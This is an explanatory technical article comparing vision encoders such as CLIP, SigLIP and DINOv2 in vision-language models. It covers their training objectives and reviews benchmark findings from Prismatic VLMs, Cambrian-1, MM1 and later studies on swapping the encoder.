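# Changing the vision encoder of a vision-language model: which mechanisms for reading images stay the same

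## How a vision encoder feeds a language model

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text and produces text in reply, such as a caption, an answer to a question about a chart, or the coordinates of an object the user named. Developers usually build one from two existing networks, one trained on images and one on text, and fit a small trainable piece between them. The image network is the vision encoder, the small piece is the connector (many papers say "projector"), and the text network is an ordinary large language model. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), an introductory textbook, uses much the same division for the whole field.

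Because the parts are separate, a developer can replace one encoder with another. For years most developers used CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Prismatic VLMs*, described it as the default for almost all such models. Findings about how language models handle images therefore often come from models that use CLIP, and they may hold for language models in general or only for those that receive CLIP's output. To tell which, one has to know what the encoder passes to the language model and how each encoder's training shaped that output.

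### From pixels to image tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is a convenient running example because its design is among the simplest for a vision-language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined a CLIP encoder to Vicuna, a chat-tuned version of the LLaMA language model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, one of the models tested in *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32.

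Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a cat on a sofa. The software pads the photograph to a square, scales it to 336 × 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values, which a linear map turns into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder passes these vectors through its layers. At every layer, self-attention updates each patch vector with information from all the others, so the output vector for the cat's ear also carries information about the rest of the cat, and possibly about the sofa. Developers usually take the patch vectors from the penultimate layer, as Karamcheti and colleagues do, following LLaVA.

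The connector maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents its input words. In the first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the connector is a single matrix $W$. It computes $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's vectors and $H_v$ the results. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. According to *X-LLaVA* (2024), 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers go in and 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers come out, where 5,120 is the width of the 13-billion-parameter language model. The term "image token" refers to each resulting vector and to the later states at the same position in the sequence.

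This kind of connector processes each patch separately. The hundredth image token depends only on the hundredth encoder vector, so a researcher can choose a patch of the image and examine what the model represents about it. Other designs lack this one-to-one correspondence. A resampler such as the Q-Former in BLIP-2 condenses the patches into fewer vectors, none of which corresponds to a single place in the image, and Flamingo brings in visual features through extra cross-attention layers.

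The model then places the image tokens in a row with the embeddings of the user's words, usually to the left of them, and the language model processes the whole row as if it were text. In the notation of Karamcheti and colleagues:

$$u_{\text{gen}} = \mathrm{LM}_\theta\big(\,[\,F_\psi(V_\omega(x_{\text{img}}))\,;\ \mathrm{embed}(u_{\text{prompt}})\,]\,\big)$$

Here $x_{\text{img}}$ is the image, $V_\omega$ the vision encoder, $F_\psi$ the connector, $\mathrm{LM}_\theta$ the language model, $u_{\text{prompt}}$ the user's text and $u_{\text{gen}}$ the reply. The semicolon denotes concatenation of sequences. Swapping the encoder changes $V_\omega$ and also $F_\psi$, because the connector has to fit the new vectors.

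Resolution and patch size determine the number of image tokens. At 336 pixels with 14-pixel patches, 24 patches fit along each side, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. The common SigLIP encoder works at 384 pixels with the same patch size. Since 384 / 14 is about 27.4, only 27 whole patches fit along each side, which gives 27 × 27 = 729 tokens and leaves the last six pixels uncovered. At 224 pixels, there are 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. A developer who replaces CLIP at 336 pixels with SigLIP at 384 therefore changes the number of vectors the language model receives as well as their contents, adding 153 tokens, an increase of 27 per cent. Karamcheti and colleagues point out that doubling the side of the image quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the time attention takes by sixteen.

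### What happens inside the language model

A language model keeps one vector, or state, for every position in its input. Write $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ the input itself: an image token fresh from the connector, or a word embedding. Each layer makes two additions to every state. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms what has gathered at each position separately. For a single attention head, and leaving out normalisation, the first addition is

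$$a_i^{(\ell)} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{(\ell)}\, W^{(\ell)}\, h_j^{(\ell-1)}$$

where the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive, sum to one, and depend on how well position $i$'s query matches what position $j$ offers.

The limit $j \le i$ makes the attention causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. When the image comes before the question, the question cannot influence the image tokens at any of the 32 layers. The same photograph after the same opening text therefore gives the same image states whether the user asks about the cat's colour or the sofa's price. For the reply to depend on the photograph, attention must carry information from image positions to text positions at some layer. Putting the image first is a convention, though. When training the first LLaVA, Liu and colleagues randomly chose whether the question or the image came first in the opening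 turn of each conversation.

At the last position the model multiplies the final state by its output matrix, which gives a score for every item in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats. Training raises the probability of the right answer, one token at a time:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i \in \text{answer}} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{img}}, u_{\text{prompt}}, x_{<i})$$

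The sum runs over answer tokens only. There is no target at the image positions, so nothing in this objective directly requires an image token's final state to favour a word that names its patch. (The logit lens applies the output matrix there all the same.)

### What CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 reward

The language model can use only what the patch vectors contain, and the encoder's pretraining largely determines that before the encoder is connected to the language model.

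Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with text from the internet. They first tried to make a network predict the caption word by word. That proved slow, and they switched to an easier task: given a batch of images and captions, work out which belongs to which. An image encoder produces a vector $x_i$ for each image, a text encoder produces $y_j$ for each caption, and both have length one, so that the product $x_i \cdot y_j$ measures their similarity. For a batch of $N$ pairs the loss is

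$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first term measures how well image $i$ matches its own caption compared with the other captions in the batch, the second measures how well caption $i$ matches its own image compared with the other images, and $t$ is a learned scale. Radford and colleagues used a batch of 32,768, so each image has 32,767 wrong captions to be distinguished from the right one. Encoding details that help with this lowers the loss. If a caption mentions a dog at the beach, encoding the dog and the beach helps. Encoding the number of stones, or which side of the picture the dog is on, helps only to the extent that captions tend to mention such things.

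The vector $x_i$ represents a whole image. The loss compares captions only with this vector, but the language model usually receives the patch vectors. In the Vision Transformer version of CLIP, $x_i$ comes from an extra position called the class token, which gathers information from the patches by attention. The patch outputs of the last layer don't affect $x_i$, so the loss doesn't constrain them. The patch states one layer earlier do affect $x_i$, because the class token still attends to them, which is one good reason to read the penultimate layer. The loss constrains these states only indirectly, though, and would be just as low if some patch position held information about the whole scene instead of its own square.

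SigLIP keeps the matching task and changes the arithmetic. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every combination of image and caption as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(z_{ij}\,(t\,x_i\cdot y_j + b)\big)$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $b$ is a learned offset that starts at −10 because wrong pairs vastly outnumber right ones. In a batch of 32,768, each image has one right caption, a rate of about 3 in 100,000. Since $\sigma(-10)$ is about 4.5 in 100,000, the predicted rate of true pairs starts roughly right. (The formula follows the paper's pseudocode because the printed equation gives $b$ the opposite sign, which does not fit the starting value of −10.) Zhai and colleagues mainly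 wanted to save memory and avoid huge batches, and they found a clear advantage over the softmax loss only at batch sizes below about 16,000. The change makes little difference to the patch vectors, since the loss still acts on one vector per image and the captions still determine what is worth encoding. Where the published CLIP and SigLIP encoders behave differently inside a vision-language model, their training data, size and resolution are at least as likely a cause as the loss.

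DINOv2 uses no text. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images, which they selected from a pool of 1.2 billion by visual similarity to existing curated collections. The method is self-distillation. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, where the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier ones. The two receive different crops of the same image. Each turns its class token into a probability distribution over a set of learned, nameless categories ($p_s$ for the student, $p_t$ for the teacher), and training pulls the student towards the teacher:

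$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum p_t \log p_s$$

A second loss works on the patches. The procedure hides some of the patches from the student while the teacher receives them all, and at each hidden position $i$ the student has to match the teacher's output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_i p_{ti} \log p_{si}$$

A further term spreads out the vectors in a batch. The image-level loss trains the encoder to represent content that stays the same from one crop to the next. The patch-level loss applies directly to the vectors that a language model would later receive, and trains them to hold what the surroundings imply about a spot, such as that it belongs to a wing or to the edge of a table. Neither loss trains the encoder to group things the way words do.

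Oquab and colleagues argue that this is an advantage because captions only approximate what an image contains, so an encoder that learns from them may drop pixel-level detail. They show images in which the main directions of variation among DINOv2's patch vectors pick out the same parts despite changes in pose, style and even the kind of object. These selected examples prove little by themselves, but DINOv2's results on dense tasks such as segmentation are consistent with the argument. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) explains more generally that, in contrastive training, the choice of what counts as a second view of the same thing controls which inputs the network represents as equivalent. The second view is a caption in CLIP and an altered copy of the image in image-only methods. DINOv2's loss is of a different type from the one in that comparison, but the same reasoning applies.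 CLIP learns similar representations for pictures that people describe alike, while DINOv2 learns them for different crops of one picture.

Replacing CLIP with SigLIP therefore keeps language supervision, while replacing it with DINOv2 removes that supervision. Karamcheti and colleagues also note that CLIP's and SigLIP's training images included sketches, diagrams and other internet graphics, which DINOv2's data lacked.

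### Which parts training changes

Developers also decide which of the three parts to update when they train the combined model. A part whose weights stay fixed is frozen.

| Recipe | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, first stage | frozen | trained | frozen |
| LLaVA, second stage | frozen | trained | trained |
| Prismatic VLMs, single stage | frozen | trained | trained |
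| LatentLens, controlled models | frozen | trained | frozen |

In LLaVA's first stage, the connector learns from 595,000 image–caption pairs to produce vectors that the language model can use without being changed itself. Liu and colleagues compare this to training a visual tokenizer for the language model. The second stage also trains the language model, using 158,000 examples of conversation, description and reasoning that GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. Karamcheti and colleagues found that skipping the first stage did not hurt performance and saved 20 to 25 per cent of the training compute. When they also trained the encoder, results got significantly worse, especially on tasks that involve locating objects. They suspected the limited amount and variety of the training data, among other possible causes, so training the encoder might still work at a larger scale.

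The last row of the table comes from *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), which built models to study image tokens rather than to win benchmarks. It paired each of three language models with CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, and trained only a three-layer connector for each of the nine pairs. This makes the encoders much easier to compare, because a given language model has the same weights with every encoder, so any difference in how it processes images has to come from the vectors it receives. If the language model were trained too, a difference could also come from how it adapted to each encoder. The setup is less realistic, though, because most models that people use have had their language model tuned on images.

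### Encoders since 2025

Newer encoders mix these approaches. SigLIP 2 (Tschannen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, February 2025) adds a captioning objective to the sigmoid loss, along with self-distillation and masked prediction much like DINOv2's. Siméoni and colleagues at Meta scaled training without text to seven billion parameters in DINOv3 (August 2025) and added a loss term to stop patch vectors from degrading over a long run. Bolya and colleagues, also at Meta, trained the Perception Encoder (April 2025) by matching images with text, as in CLIP, and found that its most useful vectors for many tasks are in intermediate layers rather than at the output. Some developers train an encoder for their own model. The Qwen team at Alibaba built the one in Qwen2.5-VL (February 2025) from scratch to take images at their native resolution.

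SigLIP 2 combines language supervision with patch-level losses, so grouping encoders by whether they had language supervision no longer also separates whole-image losses from patch-level ones. An encoder that developers have trained together with one language model is also hard to compare fairly with an outside replacement, because the language model has already adapted to it. Krojer and colleagues (2026) still used the original three encoders for their controlled models.

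## What Prismatic VLMs, Cambrian-1 and MM1 found when they changed the encoder

In 2024, Prismatic VLMs (Stanford and the Toyota Research Institute), Cambrian-1 (New York University) and MM1 (Apple) made the first systematic comparisons of CLIP with other encoders. Each group trained models with different encoders and compared their benchmark scores. All three found that models tend to score higher when their encoder was trained with language supervision, though by very different margins. They disagreed about whether to train the encoder along with the rest of the model.

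### Prismatic VLMs: four encoders at one resolution

Karamcheti and colleagues reproduced LLaVA-1.5 with their own code, then changed one choice at a time. To compare encoders, they trained four models on top of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, using CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and a Vision Transformer trained to classify photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They kept every encoder frozen and used images of 224 × 224 pixels, the only size common to all four. SigLIP had a slight advantage because its version for this image size has 400 million parameters, while a standard "Large" encoder has 307 million.

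Prismatic VLMs tested its models on twelve benchmarks. Four contain questions about photographs (VQAv2, GQA, VizWiz and TextVQA), and the answers in TextVQA depend on text in the picture. Four test localisation, where the model must write the coordinates of a box around a described object (RefCOCO, RefCOCO+, RefCOCOg and OCID-Ref). The other four cover spatial relations (VSR), counting (TallyQA), objects that are absent from the picture (POPE) and diagrams (AI2D).

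A difference of two points is large on some of these benchmarks and trivial on others, so Karamcheti and colleagues converted every score to a z-score:

$$z_{mb} = \frac{s_{mb} - \mu_b}{\sigma_b}$$

Here $s_{mb}$ is the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$, and $\mu_b$ and $\sigma_b$ are the mean and standard deviation of that benchmark's scores across all models in the study. A model's overall result is the average of its twelve z-scores. To judge a design choice, the study ran a one-sided t-test on the z-score differences between models with and without it, using a significance threshold of 0.01.

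CLIP and SigLIP came out far ahead of the other two encoders ($p = 7.11 \times 10^{-8}$). The raw scores, in per cent, show where the lead came from:

| Encoder, 224 pixels | VQAv2 | TextVQA | RefCOCO | OCID-Ref | POPE | TallyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier | 68.26 | 12.31 | 43.24 | 19.58 | 82.08 | 52.95 |
| DINOv2 | 66.29 | 12.62 | 28.65 | 8.33 | 84.84 | 57.12 |
| CLIP | 75.32 | 36.61 | 59.88 | 37.16 | 85.80 | 59.09 |
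| SigLIP | 76.32 | 40.50 | 57.94 | 37.42 | 85.07 | 63.02 |

On TextVQA, the models with CLIP and SigLIP scored about three times as high as the one with DINOv2. On POPE, where the model must say whether a given object is in the picture, the DINOv2 model scored within a point of both. On VSR, all four models scored exactly 51.47, about what a model would score by always giving the more common answer, so this benchmark could not distinguish the encoders.

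The tiny p-value means that the lead recurs across benchmarks. It doesn't measure how much the scores would change if someone retrained the same models with a different random seed, because the study's tables list one model per configuration. And with two encoders on each side, the test can't separate the effect of language supervision from the effects of other things CLIP and SigLIP share, such as the kinds of images in their training data.

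DINOv2 scored below even the ImageNet classifier on all four localisation benchmarks. This is surprising because its patch-level loss ought to help a model locate objects.

### Adding DINOv2 to another encoder

Karamcheti and colleagues also built models with two encoders. For every patch they joined DINOv2's vector end to end with the one from CLIP or SigLIP, and widened the input of the connector to fit. The language model still received one image token per patch. These models used higher resolutions, 336 pixels with CLIP and 384 with SigLIP:

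| Encoder | TextVQA | RefCOCO | OCID-Ref | TallyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.66 | 65.28 | 44.20 | 62.90 |
| CLIP + DINOv2 | 15.67 | 71.07 | 47.66 | 65.02 |
| SigLIP | 54.87 | 61.38 | 41.49 | 65.47 |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 52.18 | 73.86 | 52.82 | 67.63 |

Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP significantly improved overall performance on the twelve benchmarks ($p = 0.00164$), but adding it to CLIP did not ($p = 0.373$). It improved localisation in both cases, by more than 12 points on RefCOCO with SigLIP. So DINOv2's vectors contain useful information about where things are, even though the model that had only DINOv2 did worst at locating them. The higher resolution may explain part of the contrast. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that DINOv2 supplies low-level spatial detail that complements the "semantic" content of CLIP and SigLIP.

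The drop on TextVQA is harder to explain. The model scored 49.66 with CLIP alone and 15.67 with DINOv2 added, barely more than with DINOv2 alone at 224 pixels. The joined vectors still contained everything in CLIP's vectors, so the connector could have matched the CLIP-only model by setting its weights for the DINOv2 half to zero, but training did not produce those weights. Karamcheti and colleagues report the drop but do not explain it.

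With SigLIP, adding DINOv2 caused a much smaller but consistent loss on TextVQA. The paper's tables contain four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in whether DINOv2 accompanies SigLIP, and in all four the model with DINOv2 scored 2.4 to 4.0 points lower. The paper describes the gains from this combination as "across the board", which overstates the results for reading text.

### Cambrian-1: 23 encoders and four groups of benchmarks

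Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Cambrian-1*, compared 23 encoders. Nine had been trained with language supervision, and seven had learned from images alone, including DINOv2 at two resolutions. The other seven had been trained to outline objects, estimate depth, generate images or classify them. They again used the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna as the language model. They kept the encoder frozen while they trained the connector on 1.2 million examples, then the connector and the language model together on 737,000 instruction-tuning examples.

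Before ranking the encoders, they checked how much the benchmarks depend on the image at all, by running the models with the image switched off. On ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D this cost less than 5 per cent. On TextVQA and GQA, models without an image still scored nearly 40 per cent above random guessing. They then ran a principal component analysis on the scores of all 23 models, which finds the benchmarks that rise and fall together, and sorted the benchmarks into four groups:

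- General: MME, MMBench, SEED-Bench and GQA.
- Knowledge: ScienceQA, MMMU, MathVista and AI2D.
- OCR and chart: ChartQA, OCRBench, TextVQA and DocVQA. (OCR is optical character recognition, the reading of text in images.)
- Vision-centric: MMVP, RealWorldQA and the two halves of CV-Bench.

The knowledge group consists of the four benchmarks on which the image made little difference, so we can't learn much about encoders from it. Tong and colleagues built CV-Bench because they found the existing vision-centric benchmarks too small. It has 2,638 questions about counting, relative position, depth and distance, nearly nine times as many as MMVP.

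The 400-million-parameter SigLIP at 384 pixels ranked first overall and in three of the four task groups. On OCR and chart tasks, a large convolutional network with CLIP-style training and 1,024-pixel input scored higher. DINOv2 at 518 pixels ranked first in every group among the encoders without language supervision. When Tong and colleagues ranked it with the nine language-supervised encoders, it came last overall but fifth on vision-centric tasks, ahead of OpenAI's CLIP. The language-supervised encoders also varied a good deal, with average scores from 46.01 to 53.09.

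Linear probing, the older way of grading encoders, would have ranked them differently. In this test, researchers train a single linear layer on a frozen encoder's output to classify ImageNet photographs. At 336 pixels, DINOv2 scored 83.1 per cent and OpenAI's CLIP scored 80.3. An encoder can therefore be better at classifying photographs but less useful to a language model. Tong and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage on text to its training data, which contain many images of text. They also point to the amount of data, since some language-supervised encoders learned from up to 10 billion images, about 70 times as many as DINOv2.

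If DINOv2 mainly lacks data, more training inside the vision-language model might make up for it. Tong and colleagues tested this by raising the number of tuning examples from 737,000 to 5 million and training the encoder too. The table gives CLIP's lead over DINOv2 in points, both at 336 pixels, averaged from the benchmark scores in their appendix (with MME divided by 20, as they do, to put it on the same scale):

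| Benchmark group | CLIP's lead, 737,000 examples | CLIP's lead, 5 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| General | 6.7 | 5.0 |
| Knowledge | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| OCR and chart | 26.8 | 32.3 |
| Vision-centric | 2.7 | −0.8 |
| All sixteen benchmarks | 9.6 | 10.0 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that more data and proper tuning can narrow the gap between DINOv2 and CLIP. The gap did narrow on general tasks, and DINOv2 moved slightly ahead on vision-centric ones. The DINOv2 model trained on 5 million examples also beat the CLIP model trained on 737,000 in both the knowledge and vision-centric groups. But the overall gap did not shrink, because CLIP gained much more from the extra data on text and charts. On OCRBench, CLIP rose from 40.2 to 48.0, while DINOv2 rose only from 3.4 to 4.4 and still could not read, even though many of the 5 million examples involved text.

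TextVQA understates this failure. DINOv2 scored 44.87 on it after the smaller tuning run, but SAM, a network for outlining objects, had scored 42.37 in a comparable run, so most of DINOv2's score probably doesn't come from reading. Karamcheti and colleagues ran a variant of TextVQA in which the prompt also includes the text that a separate OCR program found in the image. Their DINOv2 model scored 44.70 with that text and 12.62 without it.

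Tong and colleagues also fused encoders. They resampled each encoder's grid to 576 positions and joined the vectors at each position, much as Karamcheti and colleagues had done. They report consistent improvements as they added encoders, with DINOv2 helping even on OCR, but two of their comparisons show no gain in the average from adding DINOv2. SigLIP with DINOv2 averaged 51.61, below the 53.09 of SigLIP alone, though resampling SigLIP's grid from 729 positions to 576 may have lost some detail. A cleaner comparison adds DINOv2 to SigLIP fused with the large convolutional network. The average barely changed (54.53 without DINOv2 and 54.52 with it), while the vision-centric group rose by about one point and the OCR and chart group fell by about one.

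The fusion method made a bigger difference. With four encoders, simply joining their outputs scored 50.1 on OCR and chart tasks. A connector in which each image token gathers information only from its own region of every encoder's grid scored 55.5.

### MM1: resolution before everything else

McKinzie, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *MM1*, wanted a recipe for models of up to 30 billion parameters and tested the options on smaller ones. For the encoder they used a language model of 2.9 billion parameters. They compared several versions of CLIP with AIM, an encoder that learns from images alone by predicting the content of an image step by step. SigLIP and DINOv2 were not in the comparison. The scores are averages over eight captioning and question-answering tasks, with zero, four or eight worked examples in the prompt:

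| Encoder | Pixels | 0 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, 600 million parameters | 224 | 36.6 | 56.6 | 60.7 |
| AIM, 3 billion | 224 | 38.9 | 60.9 | 64.9 |
| CLIP, 300 million | 224 | 36.9 | 58.7 | 62.2 |
| CLIP, about 600 million | 224 | 37.5 | 60.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP, 300 million | 336 | 39.9 | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| CLIP, about 600 million | 336 | 40.5 | 62.6 | 66.3 |

In MM1, raising the image resolution from 224 to 336 pixels added about 3 points. Doubling the size of the encoder usually added less than 1 point. Adding a set of synthetic captions to CLIP's training data added more than 1 point when the prompt contained examples.

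McKinzie and colleagues also compared types of training. They put CLIP's advantage over the smallest AIM at 0.3 to 1.5 per cent, although their table shows a difference of 2.1 with four examples. They call this result inconclusive because AIM had trained on less than half as much data. The largest AIM beat both CLIP encoders at 224 pixels, but it has several times as many parameters. Differences of a few tenths of a point deserve little weight here. McKinzie and colleagues fixed the order of the training data for all their runs because, they say, changing the random seed for that order could noticeably change the resulting model.

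### The three studies side by side

| | Karamcheti and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | McKinzie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Vicuna, 7 billion | Vicuna, 7 billion | Apple's own, 2.9 billion |
| Encoders | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2, ImageNet classifier | 23, of many kinds | versions of CLIP and AIM |
| Resolution | 224 pixels for all four | 224 to 1,024 pixels | 224 to 378 pixels |
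| Training of the combined model | 665,000 tuning examples, one stage | 1.2 million, then 737,000 | web-scale captions, documents and text |
| Scores | 12 benchmarks, as z-scores | 16 benchmarks in four groups | 8 tasks, with 0 to 8 examples |
| Lead of language supervision | large, above all on text and boxes | large on text, small on vision-centric tasks | small and inconclusive |

Image resolution affected results in all three papers. Karamcheti and colleagues found a significant gain from raising it to 336 or 384 pixels ($p = 6.05 \times 10^{-4}$), and SigLIP's TextVQA score rose from 40.50 to 52.71. Tong and colleagues saw the benefit mainly on chart and vision-centric tasks. A comparison between one encoder at 224 pixels and another at 384 is therefore partly a comparison of resolutions.

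Language supervision made much less difference in MM1 than in the other two studies, and the training images are a likely reason. AIM was trained on two billion images selected from the web, from the same family of datasets as the CLIP encoders it was compared with. DINOv2 was trained on a much smaller collection with few diagrams or pages of text. If the images matter more than the captions, we would expect a small gap between AIM and CLIP and a large one between DINOv2 and the language-supervised encoders. But the studies differ in too many other ways to settle this, including how much multimodal data the language model received.

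The training recipe can also change how the encoders rank. Prismatic VLMs advised skipping the stage that trains only the connector, but Cambrian-1 tested this across its encoders and found that the stage helped. Training the connector first on half a million examples raised one large CLIP-style encoder's average score by about 14 points, from below DINOv2 to among the best in the study. So DINOv2 might have done poorly in the single-stage comparison partly because the connector had too little training to make DINOv2's vectors usable.

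All three studies measured scores, and none examined mechanisms. They did not look at what the image tokens contained once inside the language model, or at which layers the text positions took information from them. Scores reveal little about either. For example, the model with CLIP and DINOv2 could have scored 15.67 on TextVQA because its connector discarded the information about text, or because the language model received that information and failed to use it. Two encoders with equal scores could also lead the language model to process images differently. These comparisons show that the encoder affects the output, but finding out whether a mechanism transfers from one encoder to another requires tests inside the model.

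### Why the studies disagree about training the encoder

Karamcheti and colleagues found that training the encoder along with the rest of the model hurt performance overall ($p = 0.00381$). RefCOCO fell from above 60 to 42.56 in one of their training procedures and to 19.24 in the other. Tong and colleagues found the opposite, with the average score rising from 50.49 to 52.90 for CLIP and from 53.09 to 55.27 for the larger SigLIP. They state that language-supervised encoders always benefit, which is nearly right, though one smaller CLIP-style encoder slipped from 46.01 to 45.80.

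Prismatic VLMs and Cambrian-1 disagree partly because they used different benchmarks. A third of the benchmarks in Prismatic VLMs require box coordinates, and scores fell most on those. Cambrian-1 used sixteen benchmarks, none of which require box coordinates, and its biggest gains were on text and charts, where CLIP's average rose by nearly 6 points.

The choice of benchmarks can't fully explain the disagreement, because both studies used GQA and AI2D. Both also paired CLIP at 336 pixels with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna and ran a two-stage version. In Prismatic VLMs, training the encoder lowered GQA from 62.28 to 60.08 and AI2D from 54.43 to 52.26. In Cambrian-1, it raised GQA from 62.78 to 64.24 and AI2D from 58.94 to 61.24. The remaining differences are in the training. Cambrian-1 trained the connector on about twice as many examples before the second stage and used a different mix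 of tuning data. A better-trained connector passes more useful gradients to the encoder, so Cambrian-1's encoder plausibly lost less of what it had learned. Differences in settings such as the learning rate could matter just as much. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

In MM1, whether it was better to freeze or train the encoder depended on image resolution. At low resolution a frozen encoder did better by 2.2 points, and at 1,344 pixels a trained one did better by 2.9. McKinzie and colleagues think this is because the encoder had learned at the lower resolution and had to adapt to the higher one. That can't explain why Prismatic VLMs and Cambrian-1 got different results, since both ran CLIP at its usual 336 pixels. But it fits a general pattern in which training the encoder helps when it has something new to learn and enough data to learn it from.

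*EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes the published evidence on training the encoder as mixed. In its own experiments, training the encoder greatly improved results on multimodal tasks, but that system produces vectors for comparing items and does not write text.

Researchers studying mechanisms have a separate reason to keep the encoder frozen. *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026) compares SigLIP 2 with a model that has no pretrained encoder, and keeps SigLIP 2 frozen so that the comparison measures only what the pretrained weights supply. It also includes a control with SigLIP 2's architecture and random starting weights, which separates the effect of the architecture from that of the pretraining. None of the three 2024 studies had such a control.

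### Comparisons since 2025

The 2024 studies used published encoders, so differences in language supervision always came with differences in training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from LLaVA's, separated the two in *Data or Language Supervision* by training their own encoders. They trained CLIP and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with the same architecture on the same 10 million images for 20 epochs each. Only CLIP received the captions. The two encoders scored almost equally in linear probing on ImageNet (65.8 per cent for CLIP and 66.4 for DINO). The researchers then substituted each for the encoder in LLaVA-1.5.

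The resulting models scored about the same on most tasks. On general questions CLIP scored 46.2 and DINO 46.0, and on reasoning they scored 41.2 and 41.5. The exception was reading text, where CLIP scored 47.5 and DINO 40.0. Both encoders learned from the same images, so this is good evidence that captions themselves help an encoder represent text. The near-tie on general questions also suggests that much of the gap on those questions in the earlier studies came from training data. On documents and charts both models scored about 33 per cent, which is low for multiple-choice questions, so the tie may mean only that neither model could read the documents.

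Liu and colleagues also swapped CLIP's loss for SigLIP's, and the average fell from 41.4 to 40.8, so SigLIP's high place in the earlier rankings probably doesn't come from its loss. The experiment is small by current standards, and its conclusions might not hold for encoders trained on billions of images.

*Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) trained encoders at that scale. Its Web-DINO encoders learned from web images without captions, and the largest has 7 billion parameters. With the same instruction tuning for every encoder, mostly at 224 pixels, Web-DINO matched SigLIP and SigLIP 2 on visual question answering after seeing a fifth as much data. It beat DINOv2 in every category, with large gains on text and charts. So an encoder can apparently learn to represent text from pictures of text, given enough pictures and parameters. Captions seem to make this ability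 easier to learn, as the comparison on 10 million images would suggest. The result contradicts the strongest interpretation of the 2024 results, that an encoder can't support reading without language supervision. It doesn't show that the two kinds of encoder perform equally well at the same size, because the largest Web-DINO has more than fifteen times as many parameters as the 400-million-parameter SigLIP.

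In practice, encoders trained with language supervision still lead. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoder and language model by their average score over eleven benchmarks. The top nine combinations all use versions of SigLIP 2, and less than 2 points separate first from ninth. SigLIP 2's training also includes image-only losses, so its lead can't be credited to language supervision alone.

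The ranking also shows that higher resolution can improve some scores and lower others. With the same language model, raising one version of SigLIP 2 from 256 to 384 pixels increased the DocVQA score from 15.92 to 24.62 and the TextVQA score from 39.51 to 50.33, but reduced the COCO captions score from 85.89 to 77.92. The average rose by only 0.4, so a developer who looked at the average alone would miss both changes.

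## What else changes when the encoder changes

Replacing CLIP with DINOv2 changes more than the training objective. The new encoder has learned from other images, in a different quantity, and usually differs in size, resolution and number of image tokens. Any of these can raise or lower a benchmark score. They can also alter what a researcher measures inside the language model, such as the share of image tokens that decode into fitting words, or the layers at which text positions draw on the image. Three widely used versions differ in every column:

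| Encoder | Training images | Images seen, with repeats | Parameters | Pixels per side | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L | 400 million from the web, with text | 12.8 billion | 307 million | 336 | 576 |
| SigLIP, SO400M | a Google web collection, with text | 45 billion | 400 million | 384 | 729 |
| DINOv2, ViT-g | 142 million, selected, no text | 1.9 billion | about 1 billion | 518 | 1,369 |

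The counts of images seen come from Liu and colleagues, who trained CLIP and DINO on the same data, and from *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*.

### Training images, quantity and size

An encoder trained on few images of signs, pages or diagrams may give nearly the same vector to two different words on a shop front. The model then does badly on TextVQA, and the logit lens shows no letters at those image tokens, regardless of how the language model works. Someone comparing CLIP with DINOv2 could easily attribute these failures to DINOv2's training without captions when they were caused by the lack of such images in its training data.

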